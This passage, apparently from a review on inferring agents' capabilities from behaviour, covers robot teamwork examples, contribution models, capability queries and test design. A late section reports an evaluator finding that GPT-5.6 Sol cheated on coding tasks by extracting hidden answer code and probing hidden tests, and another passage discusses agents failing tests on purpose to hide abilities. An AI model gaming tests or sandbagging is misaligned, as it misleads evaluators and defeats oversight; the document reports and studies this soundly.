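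Tisnikar and colleagues propose estimating preferences together with abilities. This would help the robot predict which of the possible plans its partner will choose, but the robot would then have to tell whether a partner who avoids tomatoes dislikes them or can't handle them.

### If the partner lets a mistake stand

Tisnikar and colleagues assume that the partner already knows both agents' abilities and corrects the robot whenever its next action conflicts with the partner's plan. The record then reflects what the partner knows about the robot's abilities, even if the robot believed something different.

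A real person trying to tidy up might not correct the robot as often as the simulated person did, who corrected about three-quarters of its actions at the start of the household test. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the person can't carry plates, and it picks one up. If she stops it and takes the plate herself, the robot's next estimate will improve. If she lets it continue, the record will match a profile without that ability, and the robot will become more confident in its mistaken belief.

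Players in the human study saw the assistant's next action and could override it. But the assistant followed a fixed policy that assumed a fully able partner, and the researchers estimated the players' abilities afterwards from recordings. So the study doesn't show whether an assistant that learned during the game would reinforce its own mistakes.

### Rating attempts instead of inferring limits

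Estimating a partner's competence is easier when the partner tries things and the observer sees whether they work. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues studied this in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents built on language models. After each interaction, an agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and notes the evidence. Four traits concern competence and four concern what psychologists call warmth, such as honesty and cooperation. The agent uses the ratings to decide what to do next.

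One of the competence traits is "execution ability", meaning how successfully the partner carried out the actions it chose, whether or not they were good choices. This is close to the definition of ability as a success rate. CE-CM, by contrast, has to estimate abilities that its partner may never have tried to use.

Abdurahman and colleagues tested the ratings in two repeated games against scripted opponents. In one, the Stag Hunt, hunting a hare always earns the agent 2. Hunting a stag earns 5, but only if the opponent also chooses the stag and succeeds. The stag is therefore the better choice if the probability that the opponent chooses it, multiplied by the probability that the opponent then succeeds, is above 0.4. The agent sees what the opponent chose and what both earned, so it can tell an unwilling opponent from one that tries and fails.

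Over 50 rounds, agents that wrote down ratings earned 15 per cent less than the best possible amount, while agents told only to reason about the history earned 65 per cent less. Most of the benefit probably came from judging cooperation better. The agents' F1 score (1 means no mistakes) for recognising cooperative opponents rose from 0.52 to 0.81, while their score for recognising competent ones rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score for competence rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

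These tests avoid the problem of options that an agent never uses, because the scripts gave each opponent a single success rate for both animals. In one example, the opponent nearly always hunted hares, and the agent rated the opponent's execution ability 5 out of 7 because the hunts succeeded. Those successes were also good evidence about whether the opponent could catch a stag. A real partner might be good at catching one animal and bad at the other, so its success with hares would be little evidence about stags.

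In more realistic tasks, such as writing code or a research proposal together, Abdurahman and colleagues measured the team's results and coordination, not whether the competence ratings were correct. The ratings improved performance in many cases, but the effect depended on which model produced them. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate every partner favourably, and its ratings often helped little. Qwen3-8B used more of the rating scale, and its ratings helped agents built on either model.

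## Watching the agent with different teammates

An observer who always watches the same pair can't separate the target agent's contribution from its teammate's. When the teammate changes, comparing several teams can show who contributed what, even if the observer sees only each team's result and no agent works alone.

### Three robots in three pairs

Suppose the most force that two robots can exert on a beam is the sum of what each can exert. Robots A and B together reach 10 newtons, and B and C reach 11:

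- A + B = 10
- B + C = 11

Replacing A with C added 1 newton, so C must be 1 newton stronger than A. But the strengths of A, B and C could be 4, 6 and 5 newtons, or 2, 8 and 3. Any value of A between 0 and 10 works, and it determines the other two. Measuring the same two pairs more carefully won't show which value is right.

Now A and C work together and reach 9 newtons. The two pairs that include A total 19, which counts A twice and B and C once each. Subtracting the 11 for B and C leaves 8, so A can exert 4 newtons, B 6 and C 5.

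*Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) treats this as a general problem in economics, where researchers often know what a team produced but not what each member added. Its method extends the "plus-minus" statistic from American team sports, which uses the same comparison as replacing A with C.

### Which pairings are enough

We can check whether a set of pairings is enough by drawing each agent as a point and each recorded pairing as a line. The totals determine every agent's contribution if every connected part of the drawing contains a loop with an odd number of agents or an agent that has also worked alone.

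An even loop fails because we can change the robots' individual values without changing any pair's total. For example, if four robots are paired A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A, we can add 1 to A and C and subtract 1 from B and D. This doesn't work in a triangle, because raising A by 1 means lowering B by 1, which means raising C by 1, which would require lowering A instead of raising it.

Suppose a factory always pairs a left-hand robot with a right-hand one. Every loop of pairings then contains an even number of robots, so the observer can't determine the robots' strengths, however many of these pairings they watch. If all the pairings are connected, the observer can rank the left-hand robots by strength and choose the strongest, but can't tell whether it can exert 5 newtons. One recording of two left-hand robots working together would determine all the strengths.

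For larger teams, each team's result gives one equation. An agent's contribution is identifiable if some weighted combination of the equations cancels everyone else's. In Bonhomme's example, workers 3 and 5 also work alone, so their solo results give their contributions. Subtracting worker 3's contribution from the result of workers 3 and 4 gives worker 4's. The result of workers 2, 4 and 5 then gives worker 2's, and the result of workers 1 and 2 gives worker 1's. This method can't separate the contributions of two workers who always appear together.

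The method assumes that contributions stay constant and that the choice of teams doesn't depend on anything else that affects the result. If a foreman pairs A with C only when the floor is slippery, the floor will lower their total, and the equations will underestimate A and C and overestimate B.

Measurement errors also make the estimate of A less precise, especially in larger loops. If each total has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 newton, the estimate from the triangle has a standard deviation of 0.87 newtons. In a loop of nine robots, it would be 1.5 newtons, because the calculation combines nine totals instead of three.

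Bonhomme applied the additive model to 6,479 economists and their articles from 1995 to 1999, measuring output by the quality of the journal. Differences between authors accounted for 33 per cent of the variance in output among single-author articles and 19 per cent among two-author articles. Many authors had written only a few articles, so the estimates of their contributions were noisy. For two-author articles, this noise would have inflated the variance attributed to authors by more than two-thirds if left uncorrected.

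### Compensation defeats the equations

A teammate that compensates contributes more next to a weak partner than next to a strong one. Suppose A, B and C can exert at most 4, 6 and 9 newtons. Each pair exerts the force needed for the beam, or its maximum if that is less.

| | Beam needs 10 newtons | Beam needs 16 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B exert** | 10 | 10 |
| **A and C exert** | 10 | 13 |
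| **B and C exert** | 10 | 15 |
| **Solution of the equations** | A = 5, B = 5, C = 5 | A = 4, B = 6, C = 9 |

With the lighter beam, every pair reaches the target because the stronger robot supplies whatever force the weaker one can't. Solving the equations then gives 5 newtons for each robot, which is more than A can exert and little more than half of what C can. This solution fits all three totals exactly, so the observer can't tell from the data that it is wrong.

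The heavier beam gives the right answer because no pair can reach the target, so every robot's limit constrains the result, provided that each robot tries its hardest. Recombining teams therefore works best when the task is changed too.

### Separating what agents want

Changing an agent's teammates can also help distinguish between two motives for the same behaviour. A chef who leaves the stove to a colleague may dislike cooking, or may want the colleague to enjoy it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers agents' rewards from their behaviour.

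In their model, each agent has *intrinsic* rewards of its own and an altruism level λ. With n agents in a group, the agent acts to maximise:

own intrinsic reward + λ / (n − 1) × sum of the others' intrinsic rewards

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. In a pair, an agent with λ = 1 values its partner's reward as much as its own, and an agent with negative λ wants its partner to do badly.

A simplified case shows how a second colleague helps. Suppose leaving the stove is worth r to the chef directly and v to the colleague, so its total value to the chef is r + λv, where λ is the weight the chef gives to the colleague's interests. With a colleague for whom v is 2, the chef behaves as if the total is 1. The chef could be selfish, with r = 1 and λ = 0, or altruistic, with r = 0 and λ = 0.5. With a second colleague, for whom v is 6, the chef behaves as if the total is 3. A selfish chef would still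 have a total of 1, so only the altruistic explanation fits both observations.

In the full problem, the observer also has to infer the colleagues' rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing one group is not enough to determine the intrinsic rewards, even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is. But if the observer sees each of n + 1 agents in two different groups of n, and those groups differ enough, the behaviour determines every altruism level exactly. It also determines the intrinsic rewards, except for a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, and three groups can be enough for both.

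"Differ enough" is formally a condition on the rank of a matrix. Roughly, the two sets of teammates must behave so differently that the same action by the agent leads to different consequences. The proof also assumes that agents follow a quantal response equilibrium, know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea in a version of the Overcooked kitchen with three simulated chefs, two of whom work each shift. They gave their method 1,000 recordings, either all of one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the altruism levels fell from 0.076 with one pair to 0.008 with three, and the error in the intrinsic rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016. Since the number of recordings was the same, the improvement came from recording more pairs.

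The benefit of recording more groups depends on the method. In randomly generated three-player games, using recordings of four groups instead of one reduced the main method's altruism error from 0.352 to 0.024. The error of another method, which modelled the agents' choice rule directly, fell only from 0.059 to 0.040.

### From rewards to abilities

This theorem concerns rewards. All the agents in it have the same known set of actions, so it proves nothing about what an agent can do. For the idea to carry over to abilities, several things would have to be true:

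- The agent's limits stay the same whoever it works with.
- Any two capability profiles lead to different behaviour with at least one of the recorded teammates.
- The observer knows the agent's goals and how it chooses, or can infer them from the same recordings.

The example of the beam at the bend shows how a change of teammate could meet the second condition. As before, turning works if the teammate stays tight, and going straight works if it swings wide. The temperature is still 0.5, and the prior probability that the target agent can't turn is still 0.2. This time, suppose the target agent knows what its teammate will do.

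With a teammate that always swings wide, an agent that can turn still goes straight with a probability of 0.83, because going straight gets the beam round. Seeing the target agent go straight therefore raises the probability of a limit only from 0.2 to 0.23. With a second teammate that cannot swing wide and always stays tight, an agent that can turn would go straight with a probability of only 0.12. If the target agent goes straight next to this teammate, the probability of a limit rises from 0.2 to 0.68.

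The less able teammate is more informative here because it can't make up for the target agent's limits. A limit that hardly affected the first pair stops the second pair. But an absolute aversion to turning would still look like an inability to turn, whoever the teammate was.

### Ability profiles in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated environments for testing how AI agents behave towards one another. In a contest based on it, 23 teams submitted agents, and the organisers tested them in 51 held-out scenarios. Each scenario combined an environment with a set of pre-programmed agents, so the submitted agents encountered different agents in different environments.

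Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the results to estimate which social abilities each submission had. The contest organisers had marked whether each scenario made any of 16 demands, such as following a convention or returning favours. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only demands that went with lower scores, which left seven. For each submission, they estimated one ability per demand and a "base chance", which is its probability of success where a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

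- If the scenario makes a demand, the factor is the submission's ability to meet it.
- If it doesn't, the factor is the base chance.

Suppose a submission has a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.5 at returning favours. In a scenario with no demands, its expected score is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. In a scenario whose only demand is returning favours, it is 0.9⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.27. Working backwards from the two scores gives the ability. Because the model multiplies the factors, a submission with no ability to meet one demand scores zero wherever that demand occurs, however good its other abilities are.

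Higher-scoring submissions tended to have higher base chances, so they did well where the scenario made none of these demands. Some lower-scoring submissions were estimated to be better at following conventions and returning favours than some higher-scoring ones. The winner used a policy written by hand for the contest's environments. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some leading submissions may have gained their advantage where cooperation brought little benefit.

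An observer who measured cooperative ability by total score would have missed this, but the estimates of individual abilities are less certain than they look in the profiles. The organisers had marked time pressure, choice of partner and ostracism in exactly the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues kept the label "time pressure", but the estimate could reflect any of the three. Some demands also occurred in only a few scenarios, and the model doesn't account for differences between the environments. It predicted scores poorly for several submissions, which Tešić and colleagues left out of their comparison of abilities.

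The profiles also describe populations, because a submission's score was the average return of all its agents in the scenario. A capable agent that covered for a weaker one could make the whole group look moderately able.

### People assigned to many teams

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, separated each person's contribution from their teammates' by assigning people to teams at random. They first tested participants alone on memorising material, recognising patterns in shapes and finding the maximum of an unknown function. The participants then solved similar problems in groups of three. Each person was scheduled to work in four groups over two laboratory visits, and the analysis covered 255 people and 343 groups.

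Weidmann and Deming used the members' individual scores to predict how well each group should do. A group can beat its prediction because of one of its members or because those three people worked well together, and we can't tell which from a single group assignment. If groups keep beating their predictions when a particular person joins them, that person is the likelier cause.

They found that some people did have this effect. A person who was one standard deviation better as a "team player" raised the group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of individual skill at the task. In simulated assignments where people didn't differ in this way, an estimate that large appeared about 2.6 per cent of the time. Being a team player was weakly correlated with skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, but not significantly with IQ.

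This is fairly good evidence that people differ, but four groups per person are too few to measure any one person precisely. Weidmann and Deming had kept a fourth kind of problem for checking. On it, groups with a higher average team-player score did better by 0.145 standard deviations, but with only 85 groups, that result was not statistically significant. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) later used repeated random assignment to estimate what managers contribute to their teams.

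The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that contributions simply add up. In the memory task, most groups divided the material so that each member memorised a different part. People remembered more of their own part when their teammates were better at reading emotions, by 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the teammates' skill. The teammates had not seen that material, so Weidmann and Deming suggest they may have helped by encouraging more effort.

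If an agent's effort depends on its teammates, a calculation that assumes each agent adds a fixed amount to the team's total will misjudge the teammates too. Suppose A contributes 4 with B but 5 with C, while B always contributes 6 and C always contributes 5. The totals are 10 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. Solving for one fixed contribution per agent gives 4.5 for A and 5.5 each for B and C, so B looks weaker than it is and C looks stronger, although neither changed what it did.

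An AI system can also be one of the partners. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) estimated 667 people's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with an AI model. They used an item response model, which relates the chance of solving a problem to the person's ability and the problem's difficulty. Accounting for difficulty matters because someone who solves eight easy problems alone and six hard ones with a partner hasn't necessarily done worse with the partner.

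The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better when working with the AI model, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann report that working with GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 23. A solo test would therefore miss part of what determines how well a person works with an AI model. Users in the medical study by Bean and colleagues gained no such advantage from their models, so a person's collaborative ability in one task may not predict much about their ability in another.

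### When a pair's result is not a sum

Some team results are not the sum of the members' contributions, even if everyone contributes the same amount every time. Suppose two robots have to keep a beam level while raising it, so they can raise it only as high as the robot with the shorter reach. Robots A, B and C can reach 40, 60 and 90 centimetres. Pairs that include A raise the beam to 40 centimetres, and B and C together raise it to 60. Solving the additive equations gives estimates of 10, 30 and 30 centimetres for A, B and C, which fit all three results exactly but are wrong for every robot.

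Three results always fit three unknown contributions, so the observer needs a fourth robot to test the assumption. If contributions add up, then splitting four robots into two pairs must give the same combined result however we do it:

(A with B) + (C with D) = (A with C) + (B with D) = (A with D) + (B with C)

If D can reach 100 centimetres, the three sums are 130, 100 and 100, so the observer can reject the additive rule. But complete compensation passes the same test, because if every pair of robots exerts the 10 newtons that a beam needs, all three sums are 20.

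Once the observer knows that the less capable robot sets the height, they can work out from the results that A's reach is 40 centimetres and B's is 60. C and D together reach 90, so one of them can reach exactly 90 and the other at least that, but the record doesn't show which is which. The most capable robot's partner always stops first, so the observer never sees that robot's limit.

In that example, each robot still has a single maximum height. With some kinds of joint work, even the ranking of two agents depends on their partners. Bonhomme also fitted a model that sorts economists into four types and lets each combination of types have its own average output:

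| Type of author | Alone | With a co-author of type 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 14.94 | 23.34 |

Type 2 authors do slightly better than type 1 authors when working alone, but much worse with a type 4 co-author. Pairs of type 1 authors average 0.59, as do pairs of type 2 authors, while pairs of type 4 authors average 23.34. If contributions simply added up, both type 1 and type 2 authors would average about 12 with a type 4 co-author, halfway between those figures. Type 1 authors come close to that, but type 2 authors fall far short. No single number for each author could reproduce both columns.

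The types are statistical groupings, and the exact pattern changed when Bonhomme used other versions of the model. Departures from an additive rule explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in the output of two-author articles. These departures would matter mainly to someone deciding who should work with whom.

This is less of a problem for a robot's joint limit, which stays the same whoever holds the other end of the beam. A co-author's contribution is much harder to trace to a fixed property like that, so a table of results for each kind of partner may be the best description available.

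## Testing the agent, or acting on what is already known

An observer who can interact with the target agent doesn't have to wait for an informative task or teammate. The household robot can ask the person to open the cupboard with the hidden latch. If she pulls at the edge and gives up, the robot can tell her about the latch and ask again. If she then opens the cupboard, the robot learns that she lacked knowledge, not ability, which it might not have learned from months of watching her cook.

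A task that needs the doubtful ability gives the agent a reason, which it lacked before, to use that ability. The third robot could place an obstacle so that every good route requires the damaged arm to bend its third joint below the doubtful angle. If a teammate has been making up for the limit, withholding that help can also reveal the limit. In the bend example, going straight was strong evidence of a limit when the teammate stayed tight, but weak evidence when the teammate swung wide.

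Asking the agent what it can do usually takes the least effort, but the answer depends on what the agent knows about itself and is willing to tell. A robot arm's controller may have no record of a worn joint, and a person who says "I can't" may mean she would rather not.

A test can also cause the accident the observer wants to avoid, such as a dropped beam. Having the arm bend its joint with nothing in its grip would be safer. This would reveal a joint that cannot reach the angle, but not a motor too weak to hold the angle under load.

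### Learning capabilities through queries

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, automate this kind of testing for agents that play simple video games. In one game, modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the hero Link has to defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The program that controls Link can press a few keyboard keys, but a user can learn little from a list of keystrokes about what the program can achieve. Verma and colleagues use "capability" to mean what the program can bring about using its own planning methods, so a software update can change its capabilities even if the available keystrokes stay the same.

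The user supplies a vocabulary of simple facts, such as "Ganon is alive", "Link is next to Ganon" and "Link has the key". The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives the agent random tasks and records the states the agent passes through.
2. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary and removes repeats. Each remaining change of state is a candidate capability. One such change starts with a live Ganon next to Link and ends with Ganon dead and his cell empty.
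3. For each fact in the vocabulary, it considers three possible conditions for using the capability: the fact must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. It treats the capability's effects in a similar way.
4. It takes two of these rival descriptions and searches for a query on which they disagree. The query consists of a starting state and one or more target states.
5. It asks the agent to get from each state to the next by whatever means it has, and discards any description that the result contradicts.

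In the paper's example, the two possible conditions for defeating Ganon are that he must be alive and that he must be dead. The query gives the agent a starting state in which Ganon is alive and a goal of reaching the same state without him. The agent succeeds, so the algorithm discards the condition that he must be dead.

A recording of Link defeating a live Ganon would have ruled out that condition too. Queries are more useful for facts that never varied in the recordings. Suppose Link was carrying the key every time he attacked. Watching him would not show whether he needs it. The algorithm could instead put him next to Ganon without the key and ask the agent to reach a state where Ganon is dead and Link still has no key. If the agent succeeds, Link doesn't need the key to kill Ganon.

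Verma and colleagues prove that the resulting descriptions fit the recordings and that the agent can carry them out. The proofs assume that actions are deterministic, that the agent can see the whole state, and that the user's vocabulary can express the capabilities. The user also needs a simulator in which to run the queries. The method's first step still draws candidate capabilities from the recordings, so it cannot test for something the agent never does in any task. It is guaranteed to eventually find every capability only if each one has some chance of appearing in the recordings.

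In the experiments, some agents searched for a way to reach the target state and others followed fixed rules of play. The rule-following agents failed many queries because following their rules would not take them through the requested states. These failures showed what the agents could do under their current rules, but another program with the same keys might have succeeded.

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to actions with chance outcomes. In its example, a café robot tries to pick up a can. The robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time, loses its charge 20 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The paper's algorithm, QACE, has the robot carry out the same instructions several times and counts the goal as reachable if the robot reaches it at least once. If the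 robot can't carry out the instructions, QACE doesn't count this as direct evidence against either description, and searches for a query from a different starting state. After identifying the possible outcomes, it estimates their probabilities from how often they occurred.

The experiments used five attempts per query. That is plenty for picking up the can, since the robot would miss five times in a row only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But an action that works 14 per cent of the time would fail all five attempts 47 per cent of the time.

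QACE needed at most 4 per cent as many samples as one competing method to reach the accuracy at which that method levelled off. The competing method also intervenes, by giving the agent distant goals to pursue, so this result shows the benefit of choosing queries carefully rather than the advantage of testing over watching.

### Does control over a partner improve the inference?

An observer who can direct its partner can choose what it sees the partner do. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, come close to testing whether this helps. They trained neural networks with a memory to play Overcooked alongside partners, some faster at preparing ingredients and others at serving soup. In the main version, the network could decide at each moment which job its partner did.

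The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict the partner's speed at each job from the network's memory. At the start of a game, the classifier did no better than one trained on random data. Its accuracy rose as the game went on, and rose considerably more for networks that could assign jobs than for networks that couldn't.

The difference has two possible explanations. First, a network that can move its partner from one job to the other can observe how fast the partner is at both. Second, it can use this information, so training rewards it for remembering. Mon-Williams and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their experiment can't separate the two, because removing control changed both the evidence available to the network and how useful that evidence was.

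A third group of networks had control but had trained with only one partner. Their memory contained more information about new partners than the memory of networks without control, even though they had never needed to tell partners apart. The better evidence they got by choosing job assignments could explain this more easily than training pressure could, though their memory may also have reflected how the game was going. A clearer experiment would give networks without control the same job assignments, in the same order, that a network with control had chosen. Any remaining difference would be due to having a use for the information.

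Control isn't necessary for adapting to a partner. In another of their experiments, the partners did only one job and the network could see only its own square of the kitchen. Networks trained with a variety of partners still delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for networks trained with a single partner.

Tisnikar and colleagues' robot also works with its partner, but it plans each task to get the chores done rather than to find out what the partner can do.

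### What successes and failures show

If an agent succeeds once, it can do the task at least some of the time. If it fails 20 times in 20 sincere attempts, it may still be able to. An agent with a success rate of 14 per cent would fail 20 independent attempts about 5 per cent of the time, so 14 per cent is the usual 95 per cent upper bound. In general, the bound after n failures and no successes is:

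1 − 0.05^(1/n)

It takes 59 failures in a row to bring this below 5 per cent, and no number of failures brings it to zero.

Success is more informative here because the question is whether the agent can ever do the task. Failure is more informative for other questions, such as whether a partner can lift its end of the beam at least nine times out of ten. A partner that reliable would fail its first two attempts at most 1 per cent of the time, so two failures are strong evidence that the partner falls short. It would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the standard.

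These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a single cause can make them all fail. Suppose an able agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it understands the instructions and never if it doesn't. There is a 20 per cent chance that the instructions are misleading, and the observer starts with even odds that the agent is able. One failure lowers the probability of ability from 0.5 to 0.22. Twenty failures with the same instructions lower it only to 0.17, and further failures hardly change it. Rewording the instructions is more effective, since three failures with three different wordings lower the probability to about 0.02 if each wording has an independent 20 per cent chance of misleading the agent.

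Repeating a test may not reveal an agent's ability if the agent isn't trying. A housemate who wants to avoid the laundry can fail to lift the basket every time someone asks. But a job applicant who wants to seem strong can't lift a weight that is too heavy for her. A test therefore protects better against exaggerated ability than against hidden ability, as long as nobody helps the agent and it can't pass without the ability.

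When an agent benefits from looking weak, its failures are poor evidence that it lacks an ability, but its successes are still evidence that it has one. The tester can sometimes change the incentive by rewarding success or penalizing failure. The tester can also hide what the result will be used for, though an agent that guesses the purpose may still fail deliberately.

### Working out which ability was missing

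Even when an agent tries and fails, the failure may not show which ability it lacked, since most tasks need several. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing performance on tasks with different demands. Suppose an AI agent in a simulated arena fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It may be bad at getting around walls, it may forget where the reward was, or it may not have learned that things continue to exist when out of sight (object permanence). If it does well on other tasks that need difficult navigation and on tasks that need a good memory, a lack of object permanence is the most likely problem.

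Burden and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical model, which they call a measurement layout. Each ability has a level and each task makes demands. The difference between level and demand determines the chance that the agent meets the demand:

1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

An ability 2 units above the demand gives a 0.88 probability of success, and one 2 units below gives 0.12. If a task needs two abilities and neither can make up for the other, the model multiplies their probabilities. It also allows for biases, such as a tendency to turn left, and for unexplained errors. Applying Bayes' theorem to the agent's results then gives its likely abilities. Unlike the item response models that Riedl and Weidmann used for people, this method doesn't require results from a large group of test-takers.

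To check the answers, the researchers split into two teams. One simulated the results of 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer the strengths and weaknesses from the results. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed because of one other weakness.

The model did not identify the agents that the first team called "fraudsters", which appeared to have object permanence but used a trick, such as going to the last place where they had seen the reward. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. All the other object permanence tasks used platforms, and the model did not include task type as a possible cause, so it wrongly inferred that the agent lacked object permanence and also had trouble with platforms. The model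 could explain the results only by the causes included in it, just as an observer cannot identify the true capability profile if it is missing from their list.

Tešić and colleagues later used measurement layouts to estimate ability profiles for Melting Pot, and demands that always occurred together caused a similar problem.

### One record and three estimates

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person, not by how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers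 couldn’t measure it*).

The model often passed, or tried to pass, by breaking the rules. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

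| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The record shows that the model cheated on certain tasks, but not whether it could have solved them honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as failures underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well it can get a passing score by any means, including cheating.

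Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the estimate will be too high. Excluding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

Running the same tasks again would mostly produce more cheating. Repeating the tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative, because the model would then have to solve them or fail. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

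METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

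### When a test is worth its cost

METR could reach its main conclusion without settling the time horizon, and an observer can often choose an action without settling every question about an agent's ability. Suppose a robot and its partner can carry a beam along a narrow route with a tight bend, or take a detour. The narrow route is worth 10 if the partner can turn and 0 if it can't. The detour is worth 6 either way. If p is the probability that the partner can turn, the narrow route is worth 10p on average, so without a test the robot should take it only if p is above 0.6.

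Now suppose that a perfect test costs 1. If the partner passes, the robot takes the narrow route, and otherwise it takes the detour. Testing first is therefore worth:

10p + 6(1 − p) − 1 = 5 + 4p

The expected payoff from testing is higher than the detour's 6 if p is above 0.25, and higher than the narrow route's 10p if p is below about 0.83. The test is worth running when p is between these values.

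| Probability that the partner can turn | Narrow route | Detour | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

The test adds most when the observer's probability that the partner can turn is 0.6, where the two routes are equally good. At 0.5, the observer is more uncertain about the partner, but the test is less likely to change the observer's decision. If a partner that can turn passes the test only 80 per cent of the time, the range in which testing is worthwhile shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.74.

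A test is worth more if the observer can use the result again. For ten carries with the same two routes, one test is worthwhile if p is above 0.025. The upper limit stays at 0.83, because a robot that tries the narrow route and fails also learns that its partner can't turn. Above 0.83, the robot does better to skip the separate test and try the narrow route on the first carry. This calculation assumes that a failed carry loses only the value of that carry. If the beam might also break, testing first would be better at some values of p above 0.83 too.

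The observer doesn't need to distinguish between profiles that call for the same action. If two profiles differ only in a wrist joint that neither route uses, testing the wrist would not affect the choice of route for this carry. In the household example, the robot can deliver the blanket without knowing which of the two bedroom abilities the person lacks, and wait to ask until someone has to fetch something from the bedroom.

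### Planning with the question still open

Ye and colleagues gave their observer no opportunity to test its partner before the new task. An observer in that position can plan for the most probable profile, for its whole belief, or for every profile that is still possible. These plans can all be different. Suppose there is also a middle route, which the partner can manage if it can turn at least halfway:

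| Route | Partner turns fully (0.40) | Partner turns halfway (0.35) | Partner can't turn (0.25) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Middle | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

An observer that plans for the most probable profile takes the narrow route, which has the lowest average value and fails 60 per cent of the time. One that requires a plan that works for every possible profile takes the detour. One that averages over all the profiles, weighting each by its probability, takes the middle route.

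In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) compare similar strategies for simulated robots. They first find every constraint under which the demonstrations would be locally optimal. They then treat the demonstrations as equally likely under each, so the observer's prior alone determines how probable each constraint is.

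Their planner can look for the safest plan, or for the plan with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of being safe. By this ratio, a route with a cost of 4 and a 50% chance of being safe scores 8, so a route with a cost of 7 that is certain to be safe is better. The robot follows its plan until it learns something new, for example by bumping into an obstacle. It then updates its belief and switches to another plan if necessary.

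One test involved a limit on the robot itself. A drone had to carry a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size, and the researchers modelled the weight as an unknown limit on how hard the drone's motors could work. A single demonstration showed that the drone could reach 97.85 on their scale. The limit had not constrained the demonstration, so it could be anywhere from 97.85 to 100.

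In the new task, the drone had to reach its goal within 30 steps, and no plan could do this under every motor limit and obstacle that remained possible. The planner that used the whole belief routed the drone over every place where the obstacle might be. This risked exceeding the motor limit, and the planner had other plans ready in case that happened. This planner averaged 0.54 violations of the true constraints per task. An optimistic planner, which avoided only what was certainly forbidden and replanned after each violation, averaged 9.10. A third planner, which drew possible constraints at random and tried to satisfy as many as it could, averaged 1.30.

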